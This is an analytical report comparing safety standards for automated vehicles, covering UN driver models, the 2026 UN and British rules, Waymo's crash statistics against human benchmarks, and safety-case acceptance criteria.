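This tests each type of situation separately, and within each type it comes close to case-by-case dominance. Unlike a clinical trial, a simulation can put the automated system and the model driver into the same event, but the result is only as informative as the driver model.

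Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers. They reconstructed each event from video, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Fixed-threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
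| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The three crashes matter because real drivers had avoided them. An automated car could crash in the same circumstances, and an assessor who relied on the fixed-threshold model would excuse it. Such a crash would be a negative flip relative to the real drivers, but the test wouldn't count it.

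All three happened when the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model does not account for sideways speed. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts out of a 3.5-metre lane at 0.5 metres per second, it is about 10 centimetres over the line when the model's reaction time ends. At 1.5 metres per second, it is about 1.25 metres over.

The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault and brakes too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. A model that has already slowed down for a harmless drift may avoid a sudden cut-in that no human could have avoided. A crash in that situation would then count as preventable, and the automated system would face a stricter standard than the regulation intends.

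The study is small, so the fixed-threshold model's three failures in 24 potential crashes are consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The comparison also favored the real drivers, because it included only near-crashes, which all 38 drivers had kept from becoming crashes. Olleja and colleagues think this made little difference, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers consider the group closer to average, or worse, than to careful, so a model of a careful driver should have done at least as well. The study supports replacing or improving the models for cut-ins, but it did not test the other two situations.

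### The UN rules of June 2026

The rules adopted in June 2026 cover far more than lane keeping, applying to any system that takes over the whole task of driving, including systems that hand control back to a person when conditions change. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

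Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) rather than pass fixed tests. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety and monitor its vehicles after sale. A UN meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) notes that the rules rely on these elements more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

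The rules have two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of member states at 62, so at least 13 would have to object to block it. More than half of the members voted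 in June, all in favour, so a block is unlikely.

The requirement to match a competent and careful driver applies to a system's level of safety "as a general concept". It is therefore a standard for overall safety, with a higher baseline than Germany's. A system could meet it while handling some situations worse than a careful driver, if it made up for this in others.

The ban on unreasonable risk limits how far good overall performance can make up for particular weaknesses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, an engineering standards body, for guidance on monitoring vehicles in use. Under the proposal, an analysis of a weakness's frequency and severity would determine whether it was an unreasonable risk within the system's operational design domain. A car that beat careful drivers overall but regularly drove into emergency scenes could fail this test, while one that occasionally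 braked too hard at roundabouts probably would not. The test would protect people from serious failures in particular situations without requiring the car to be at least as good as a human in every situation.

Another SAE proposal would require manufacturers to investigate the cause of every collision during approval testing and, if the system had contributed, to show before approval that they had dealt with the cause. Such a collision would not by itself disqualify the system, but the manufacturer could not dismiss it by pointing to a good average safety record.

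The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles similarly require manufacturers to show that a system is free of unreasonable risks to occupants and other road users "in the relevant scenarios". An aggregate figure alone would not be enough, because the evidence has to cover the situations the vehicle will meet.

The definition of a competent and careful driver is less clear. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept. The manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine several methods, and the guidance gives no method preference. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

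This flexibility makes it easier for one regulation to cover robotaxis, lorries and private cars in many countries. But two manufacturers could claim to meet the same standard while measuring their systems against very different drivers. For example, one of the two driver models in Regulation 157 braked later than ordinary drivers, and the other braked earlier.

### Britain's Act and draft principles

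The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. Both aims concern aggregate safety, but a vehicle can meet either one without meeting the other.

Suppose automated cars have the same crash rate as Goodall's careful drivers, 1,347 per 100 million miles, and replace average drivers, who have 2,020. Crashes fall by a third if people travel as much as before. If cheap rides lead them to travel 50% more by car, the reduction disappears, even though every car still matches a careful driver. Cars with 1,700 crashes per 100 million miles would make the roads safer if travel stayed the same, but they would crash more often than careful drivers.

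The choice of baseline followed years of disagreement. While preparing the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards.

| Standard | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | A total, measured against a strong baseline |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | Every crash the vehicle causes counts as a failure |
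| Safer overall than the average human driver | The aggregate-benefit standard |

The fault-based standard is the closest to case-by-case dominance. If the baseline driver never causes a crash, every crash the automated vehicle causes is a negative flip. But this standard could excuse a vehicle that failed to avoid other people's mistakes, such as the sudden cut-ins in Regulation 157. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore recommended in 2022 that the government choose and publish the standard.

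In the draft principles of June 2026, the government proposes safety "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers", though the Act would allow it to demand more. *Automated vehicles* gives two main reasons for not demanding more: nobody has defined a measurable standard above the careful driver, and requirements beyond the UN rules could delay vehicles that would prevent injuries.

The argument about delay also counts against the careful-driver standard, which would exclude the car with 1,700 crashes per 100 million miles. A defender of the standard could reply that a stricter baseline leaves room for error, so the roads may still become safer even if a vehicle turns out somewhat worse than its manufacturer predicted or people travel more.

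The draft describes a careful and competent driver by behaviour rather than by crash rate. It covers controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach to lane-keeping systems, defining a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

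Behaviour is a useful standard because examiners can assess it before a vehicle has a long record on the road. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. Inferring safety from behaviour is reasonable for people, since a person who handles a varied test well can usually cope with similar situations elsewhere. The inference is weaker for software, which may drive smoothly for hours and then misread an object that any learner would recognise. The department expects automated vehicles to bring some new kinds of risk, so the Act also requires the government to monitor the vehicles in use and publish an annual report on whether they meet both aims.

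One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in the department's public workshops suggested a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against it because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates also vary by type of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Collision statistics become available only after vehicles have been authorised and are in use, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

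The lack of data is a strong objection for deaths but a weaker one for minor collisions. Suppose careful drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. For minor collisions, on Goodall's figures, about 220,000 miles without a crash of any kind would be enough, although a fleet that had a few crashes would need to drive further. A target for minor collisions would be practical much sooner, but a car that rarely has them may still be dangerous at high speed.

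If manufacturers choose to compare their vehicles with human drivers, the draft requires those drivers to be sufficiently representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. The places and circumstances must also be comparable. A company could not, for example, compare its record in sunny American suburbs with that of all drivers in Britain.

### How much extra risk may one group bear?

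The UK draft is less strict about groups that lose out than the EU expert group's advice is. Its sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", but according to the text beneath it, they need only avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This seems to allow an increase in a group's risk that is not disproportionate, even though "for all" might suggest that every group must gain.

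Suppose that human drivers in a city seriously injure 1,000 people a year, and that automated cars would change the figures as follows.

| Group | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 700 | 400 |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 206 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 706 |

The automated cars have a positive risk balance and would satisfy Germany's rule 2. They would fail the EU group's recommendation because pedestrians face 3% more risk. Under the UK draft, the answer depends on what "disproportionate" means. Six extra injuries are few compared with the 300 that car occupants avoid, but pedestrians are the only group to lose, and most of the benefit goes to people who are already better protected. The department also wrote, in its explanation but not in the draft principle, that overall improvement should not come at the expense of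 any group's safety, which would rule out the six extra injuries.

The government opened a consultation on this wording on 17 June 2026. A clearer version could state the largest increase allowed for any group, and whether a larger benefit to others could justify a larger increase.

The EU wording avoids this uncertainty but is hard to enforce strictly. To estimate a 3% difference to within about three percentage points, researchers would need roughly 8,500 pedestrian injuries under each kind of driving. At about 200 injuries a year, collecting that many would take more than 40 years. A regulator that applied the EU recommendation would therefore have to tolerate some uncertainty about each group, much as a clinical trial does with a non-inferiority margin. The UK wording allows such a margin but doesn't set one.

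The two texts also define groups differently. The EU group's examples are all defined by how people travel, so wheelchair users would normally count as pedestrians. The average for pedestrians might then not show a rise in wheelchair users' risk. The UK draft refers to "any group", and its seventh principle mentions children, older adults and disabled people. It may protect more groups than the EU recommendation, though less strictly.

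## What does the record of driverless cars show under each standard?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the largest public record of driverless cars. Per mile, its cars are in about 80% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, so they meet the aggregate-benefit standard for injuries. They are also safer for pedestrians, and probably for cyclists and motorcyclists. They fail case-by-case dominance against a careful driver, because they have caused some crashes that such a driver would almost certainly have avoided. They have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses. There is still too little evidence on deaths for a firm conclusion.

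### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It calculates the crash rate for human drivers by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drive. Waymo explains how it adjusts for several differences between the two sets of records.

The figures for human drivers cover only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leave out freeways. Because crash rates also vary within a county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate of injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police. It does not correct for underreporting of crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

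Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's record is like one driver's, so comparing it with the total number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

The main peer-reviewed study to use this approach is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment than the human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%).

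By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with average drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
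| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

These figures include every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault. Injury crashes are also less frequent in each of the five cities, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They included doubtful cases, which counts against the automated cars, and did not correct for crashes that people fail to report.

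Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same urban areas would have had about 203, so the reduction was 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The agreement is reassuring, but the two human benchmarks are far apart. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's cars drive mainly in dense parts of the city and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The next table shows how much the choice of benchmark affects the result for Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

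| Benchmark | Injury crashes expected in 271 million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 82% |
| Waymo's own, without the correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| IIHS regional rate | 404 | 55% |
| IIHS regional rate, lowered by a third for careful drivers | 270 | 32% |

The last row uses Goodall's estimate for careful drivers, which covers all crashes and is only a rough guide to injuries. The last two rows are also biased against Waymo, because its 183 crashes include minor alleged injuries that would never appear in police records. Waymo's cars still come out ahead, so the direction of the result is secure, but its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

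Koopman and Widen worried about a "risk subsidy" because newer cars are safer whoever drives them. To address this, a study of insurance claims by Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones.

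A better objection is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect across all American operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes studied, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. But these figures only measure how bad a crash is once it happens. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes.

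Teoh and colleagues agree that Waymo's cars crash less often where they have been tested, but do not accept that doing better than the average driver is enough to make the cars "safe". They also warn against extending the result to new cities or other companies. None of the cities studied has much snow, for example, and neither comparison covers freeways.

Lower crash rates per mile also do not show whether driverless cars meet the second aim of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which is safer roads overall. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that total crashes could rise only if its service increased travel by more than 80%. If every robotaxi ride replaced a car journey, people would have to travel about 5.6 times as far before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds some risk from the first mile.

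### Other operators

No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a comparable rate. The IIHS sample included 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Without the miles driven, these counts can't show whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) included mileage for Cruise in San Francisco, but only about 750,000 driverless miles.

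Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. A language model sorted the written reports into crash types. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, the automated car was far less often the one that hit the other from behind. This held when Jang left out the largest operator, though with a wide interval. However, a company whose cars had every type of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix as they do, so these results can't show that Zoox or anyone else meets the aggregate-benefit standard.

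### Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and occupants

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with both benchmarks, using the IIHS rates for police-reported crashes that involved each kind of road user.

| Road user involved | Waymo injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Expected, IIHS regional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) | 23 |
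| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) | 14 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% (64–92%) | 14 |

Pedestrians are safer on either benchmark. For cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo's benchmark shows a large and statistically significant reduction, but the IIHS rates do not, because nine or eight crashes could easily occur by chance when 14 are expected. The IIHS rates are probably too low, since they include suburbs where few people cycle. The benefit to cyclists is therefore likely, but the evidence for it, unlike the evidence for pedestrians, depends on Waymo's adjustments.

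The direct IIHS comparison of cyclist crashes looks worse, with Waymo's rate 1.19 times the human one. But that figure comes from three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The result is not evidence that Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more often than human drivers do, though it also can't rule out a rate three times as high.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of injured occupants. The closest measure is the rate of airbag deployments in its own cars, which is 0.05 per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars. This suggests that passengers are much safer too.

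The total for pedestrians does not count children and wheelchair users separately. Suppose that wheelchair users account for 1% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected, or about one crash. Even if Waymo's cars had never hurt a wheelchair user, the record would be consistent with three times the human risk. If children account for 5%, or about five expected crashes, a record of none would show a reduction of at least a third, but one or two crashes would not establish whether the risk was lower. The data can therefore be used to check the EU expert group's demand that no category of road user face more risk for pedestrians as a whole, but not yet for these smaller groups.

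Waymo's cars also had fewer injury crashes than expected in every crash type for which the company gives figures, although the reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes. But these types are broad, and none is limited to cars approaching a stopped school bus.

### School buses and other failures

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars, and schools in Atlanta reported six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In some incidents, the car slowed or stopped before driving past the bus.

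Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The recall was a software update, which Waymo told NHTSA it had finished installing by 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents came after the update.

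The update may still have had an effect. NHTSA began its first investigation only in October 2025, so most of the period it examined came after the update, and Waymo's fleet was driving more miles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published the total. NHTSA has also yet to decide whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says that it has had no school bus citations since March. Still, if the remedy had been complete, NHTSA would have found few incidents after the update.

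Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Judged only by outcomes, these violations are not negative flips, because nobody ended up worse off. But they show a risk in one type of situation that would not appear in crash statistics until a car hit a child. People pass stopped school buses too, and without knowing how often, no one can say whether Waymo's cars are worse than the average driver, though they are clearly worse than a careful one, who would stop and wait.

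For actual crashes, the best independent evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues, who judged the Waymo car to be the main cause of five of its 64 driverless crashes and possibly the main cause of another five. A careful driver would probably have avoided most of these. That is enough to fail case-by-case dominance, even though Waymo had 139 fewer crashes in total than expected from human drivers. The count could also miss some negative flips. For example, a robotaxi that brakes hard for no reason may not be judged the main cause when the car behind runs into it.

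Other failures occur after a crash has begun. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her, probably making her injuries worse. An attentive driver might have been unable to avoid hitting her, but would have had good reason to stop and stay put.

Sometimes nobody can yet say whether a human driver would have done better. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. The Verge Today reports that the car was going about 17 mph and, by Waymo's account, had braked to about 6 mph when it struck the child. The comparison depends on when the child came into view and whether a careful driver would already have been going slower near a school.

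### Serious crashes in 2026 and who caused them

A fatal crash in Dallas in August shows why involvement must be distinguished from fault. Police said a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The serious crashes below followed a similar pattern. Most of the details come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, which appear in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* and other pages on that site.

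| Month and place | Reported sequence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June, Scottsdale | A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light | The Machine Record |
| July, Los Angeles | A car hit a pedestrian, crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo | The Machine Record |
| July, Miami Beach | A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo | The Machine Record |
| September, Los Angeles | A speeding SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo that was slowing down | The Machine Record |
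| October, Atlanta | A speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped | The Machine Record |

If these accounts are right, a careful human in the Waymo's place would probably have been in the same crash, so none of the crashes is a clear negative flip. But the accounts are mostly a company's descriptions of its own crashes, and they aren't findings of fault. Jang gives a reason to be cautious about such descriptions. In 26 crashes across all operators, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but a language model that read the companies' narratives recognised this in only seven.

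The record should also leave out cars that depend on a human supervisor. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) describes the death in October of a 71-year-old pedestrian killed by a Tesla that was reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode. Tesla has sold that mode for use under a driver's supervision, so the crash is weak evidence about driverless cars.

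### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation can supply some of the counterfactuals that road statistics lack. Waymo reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers involved. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The 100% result is easier to achieve. A driver who starts a fatal conflict has often sped, run a light or drifted out of lane, and any sober, attentive person would avoid most such crashes by not doing those things. The 82% result is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

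Waymo also has a reference model of an attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which plays the same role as the simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157. If NIEON avoided a crash among the software's remaining 18%, that crash would be a negative flip against an attentive driver.

Even then, the choice of crashes limits what the replays can show, because a real driver failed in every one. In terms of the worked example, Waymo looked only at the 300 cases that people got wrong, where software can match people or improve on them. Such a study would never include the 80 cases that only the AI got wrong. To find those, researchers would have to replay ordinary driving and near-crashes that people handled well, as Olleja and colleagues did when they tested the UN's driver models.

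### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are so rare that even a safe fleet needs an enormous mileage to prove itself. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is about e^(−rm). That chance falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in m miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 3/m. To show that its rate is below r, it needs

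miles without a death ≈ 3/r.

The American rate is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is about 273 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost meet that requirement. But any death raises it, and 1.1 may be the wrong baseline because it includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and counts vehicles in crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

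| Fatal events in the fleet's record | Miles needed to beat 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 430 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 570 million | 285 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 350 million |

At the IIHS rate, average drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had three known crashes with serious injury or death up to June 2026, so at most three known crashes were fatal. The record is long enough to show that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than average drivers if no more than one of the three was fatal, but too short if two or three were. Careful drivers have a rate a third lower, and the record would be long enough to show an improvement on them only if none of the crashes was fatal. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant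 result and doesn't report deaths separately.

Even a fleet with half the rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles would average about 1.5 deaths in 273 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. It would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its rate was below 1.1. Waymo would take about seven more years to reach that total at the 4 million miles a week that The Verge Today reported earlier in 2026, or less time if its fleet keeps growing. A larger improvement would take less driving to prove, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains for crash rates in general.

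For now, the steep fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it doesn't rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing many lesser crashes. Showing that a fleet is no more dangerous to a particular group would take even longer. If the group accounts for a tenth of all deaths, the fleet would need ten times as many miles as it would for the whole population.

All these calculations also assume that the fleet's driving doesn't change over time. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and a recently introduced fault would hardly alter the total. Restarting the count after every update would make it impossible in practice to prove anything about deaths, so a company has to judge each new version mainly on other evidence before releasing it.

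## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The deployment standard determines what "acceptably" means. A developer can use an average to show that a system is less harmful than people overall, but an average is not enough to show that the system is no worse than people in any kind of situation. The usual criteria for automated driving fall between these two standards or combine them, and none requires case-by-case dominance.

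Companies need a safety case because a new version of a system has no safety record of its own before release. Industries such as offshore oil developed the format, often after disasters, and developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to use it. The UN rules of June 2026 require makers of automated driving systems to produce a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. It starts from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The table shows the parts of a safety case, with a made-up example.

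| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that evidence could support or refute | The car avoids pedestrians who step into the road at least as well as an attentive driver |
| Evidence | Supplies the facts | Results of simulated encounters with pedestrians |
| Argument | Explains why the facts support the claim | The simulations cover the streets and speeds at which the car will drive |
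| Assumption | States what the case relies on without proving it | Pedestrians behave around driverless cars as they do around other cars |

A safety case with good evidence still fails if its argument is bad. A thousand successful tests in daylight, for example, are weak evidence that a car will drive safely at night. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore recommends that a case also include a "confidence argument", which gives reasons to trust the process behind the evidence. One reason to doubt that process is that engineers with different experience can estimate the same risk differently.

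Engineering standards don't specify whether the top claim should concern average harm or harm in each kind of situation. UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall level of risk determined in the safety case, so whoever writes the case sets the level. ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but does not list those concepts. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

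### Five acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is the test that a system must pass for a claim to hold. Five are common in transport.

| Criterion | What it requires | Can less of one hazard make up for more of another? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm overall than human driving | Yes |
| GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) | A new system at least as good overall as the comparable existing one | Yes |
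| Minimum endogenous mortality | A fixed ceiling on the risk of death that a system adds for any one person | Yes, below the ceiling |
| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Further reductions in risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit | Only where reducing one risk increases another |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable in the circumstances | Not if the remaining hazard is unreasonable in itself |

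Developers usually express a positive risk balance as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has a stricter version, which applies separately at three levels of injury:

k × injury rate with the system < injury rate with human drivers.

The factor k sets the margin. If k is 2, the system must have less than half the human rate at every level of injury. A car that prevented thousands of minor injuries but caused a few more deaths would fail. But fewer rear-end crashes could make up for more crashes at junctions, as long as the total at each level of injury was low enough.

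GAMAB comes from French railways. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as a requirement to exceed the safety of existing or previous systems, although the French name means only "globally at least as good". It is useful for updates because a new version can be compared with the one it replaces. If a new robotaxi is compared with last year's robotaxi instead of a human driver, it must preserve the overall safety gained so far. But "globally" refers to the whole system, so the new version may handle some situations worse.

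Minimum endogenous mortality, another railway criterion, sets a fixed limit on risk instead of comparing a system with existing practice. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between 5 and 15, which the European rail standard EN 50126 puts at 2 per 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add about a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The limit is harder to meet when people use the system more. At the American rate of 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, someone who travels 10,000 miles a year has a risk of death of about 11 in 100,000, so a robotaxi would have to be about 11 times safer than human drivers to pass. For someone who rides only 500 miles a year, a robotaxi almost twice as dangerous as human drivers would pass.

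ALARP, the main British criterion, doesn't depend on a human baseline either. A car ten times safer than human drivers fails if its maker has left out a cheap fix that would prevent further deaths, while one more dangerous than human drivers could in principle pass if every remaining improvement cost far too much.

ALARP also doesn't always identify a single best design. Menon and Alexander give the example of object-detection software in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. If engineers make the software more sensitive, the car misses fewer real obstacles but brakes more often for imaginary ones. Suppose that one setting leads to 4 injured pedestrians and 16 people injured in rear-end crashes each year, and another leads to 6 and 14. If no affordable change would reduce the total of 20, both designs can be ALARP, and the engineer has to choose which group will have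 more injuries.

To decide whether a product meets the criterion of "absence of unreasonable risk", American regulators consider how useful it is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible. Koopman and Widen observe that regulators usually apply this criterion to one feature at a time, through recalls, and that banning a whole vehicle for a poor overall crash rate would be a dramatic change. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles also define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but they use human driving as the baseline. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), it remains unclear how, in practice, manufacturers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

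### One claim in Waymo's safety case

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. The table shows one branch of the case, from that claim down to the evidence. This branch covers collisions that begin with someone else's mistake.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The driverless ride service poses no unreasonable risk, given its vehicles, area, conditions and size |
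| Kind of hazard | Driving behaviour, as opposed to the design of the vehicle or the running of the service |
| Acceptance criterion | The software avoids collisions at least as well as NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, in each group of scenarios |
| First supporting claim | This criterion is a reasonable one |
| Second supporting claim | The tests give credible evidence that the software meets it |
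| Evidence | Simulated conflicts, scored for collisions and serious injuries |

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company produces this evidence. Engineers assemble scenarios for the area and conditions in which the cars will drive, then run all of them on the software they intend to release. They also report how the new area differs from earlier ones and which scenarios they have added.

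This branch covers only conflicts that another road user starts while the car's equipment is working normally. Its evidence is also weaker for the most severe crashes. Other branches have to cover sensor failures and dangerous turns by the Waymo car itself. The whole case therefore depends on the company's list of hazards being sufficiently complete, which testing on the known hazards cannot prove.

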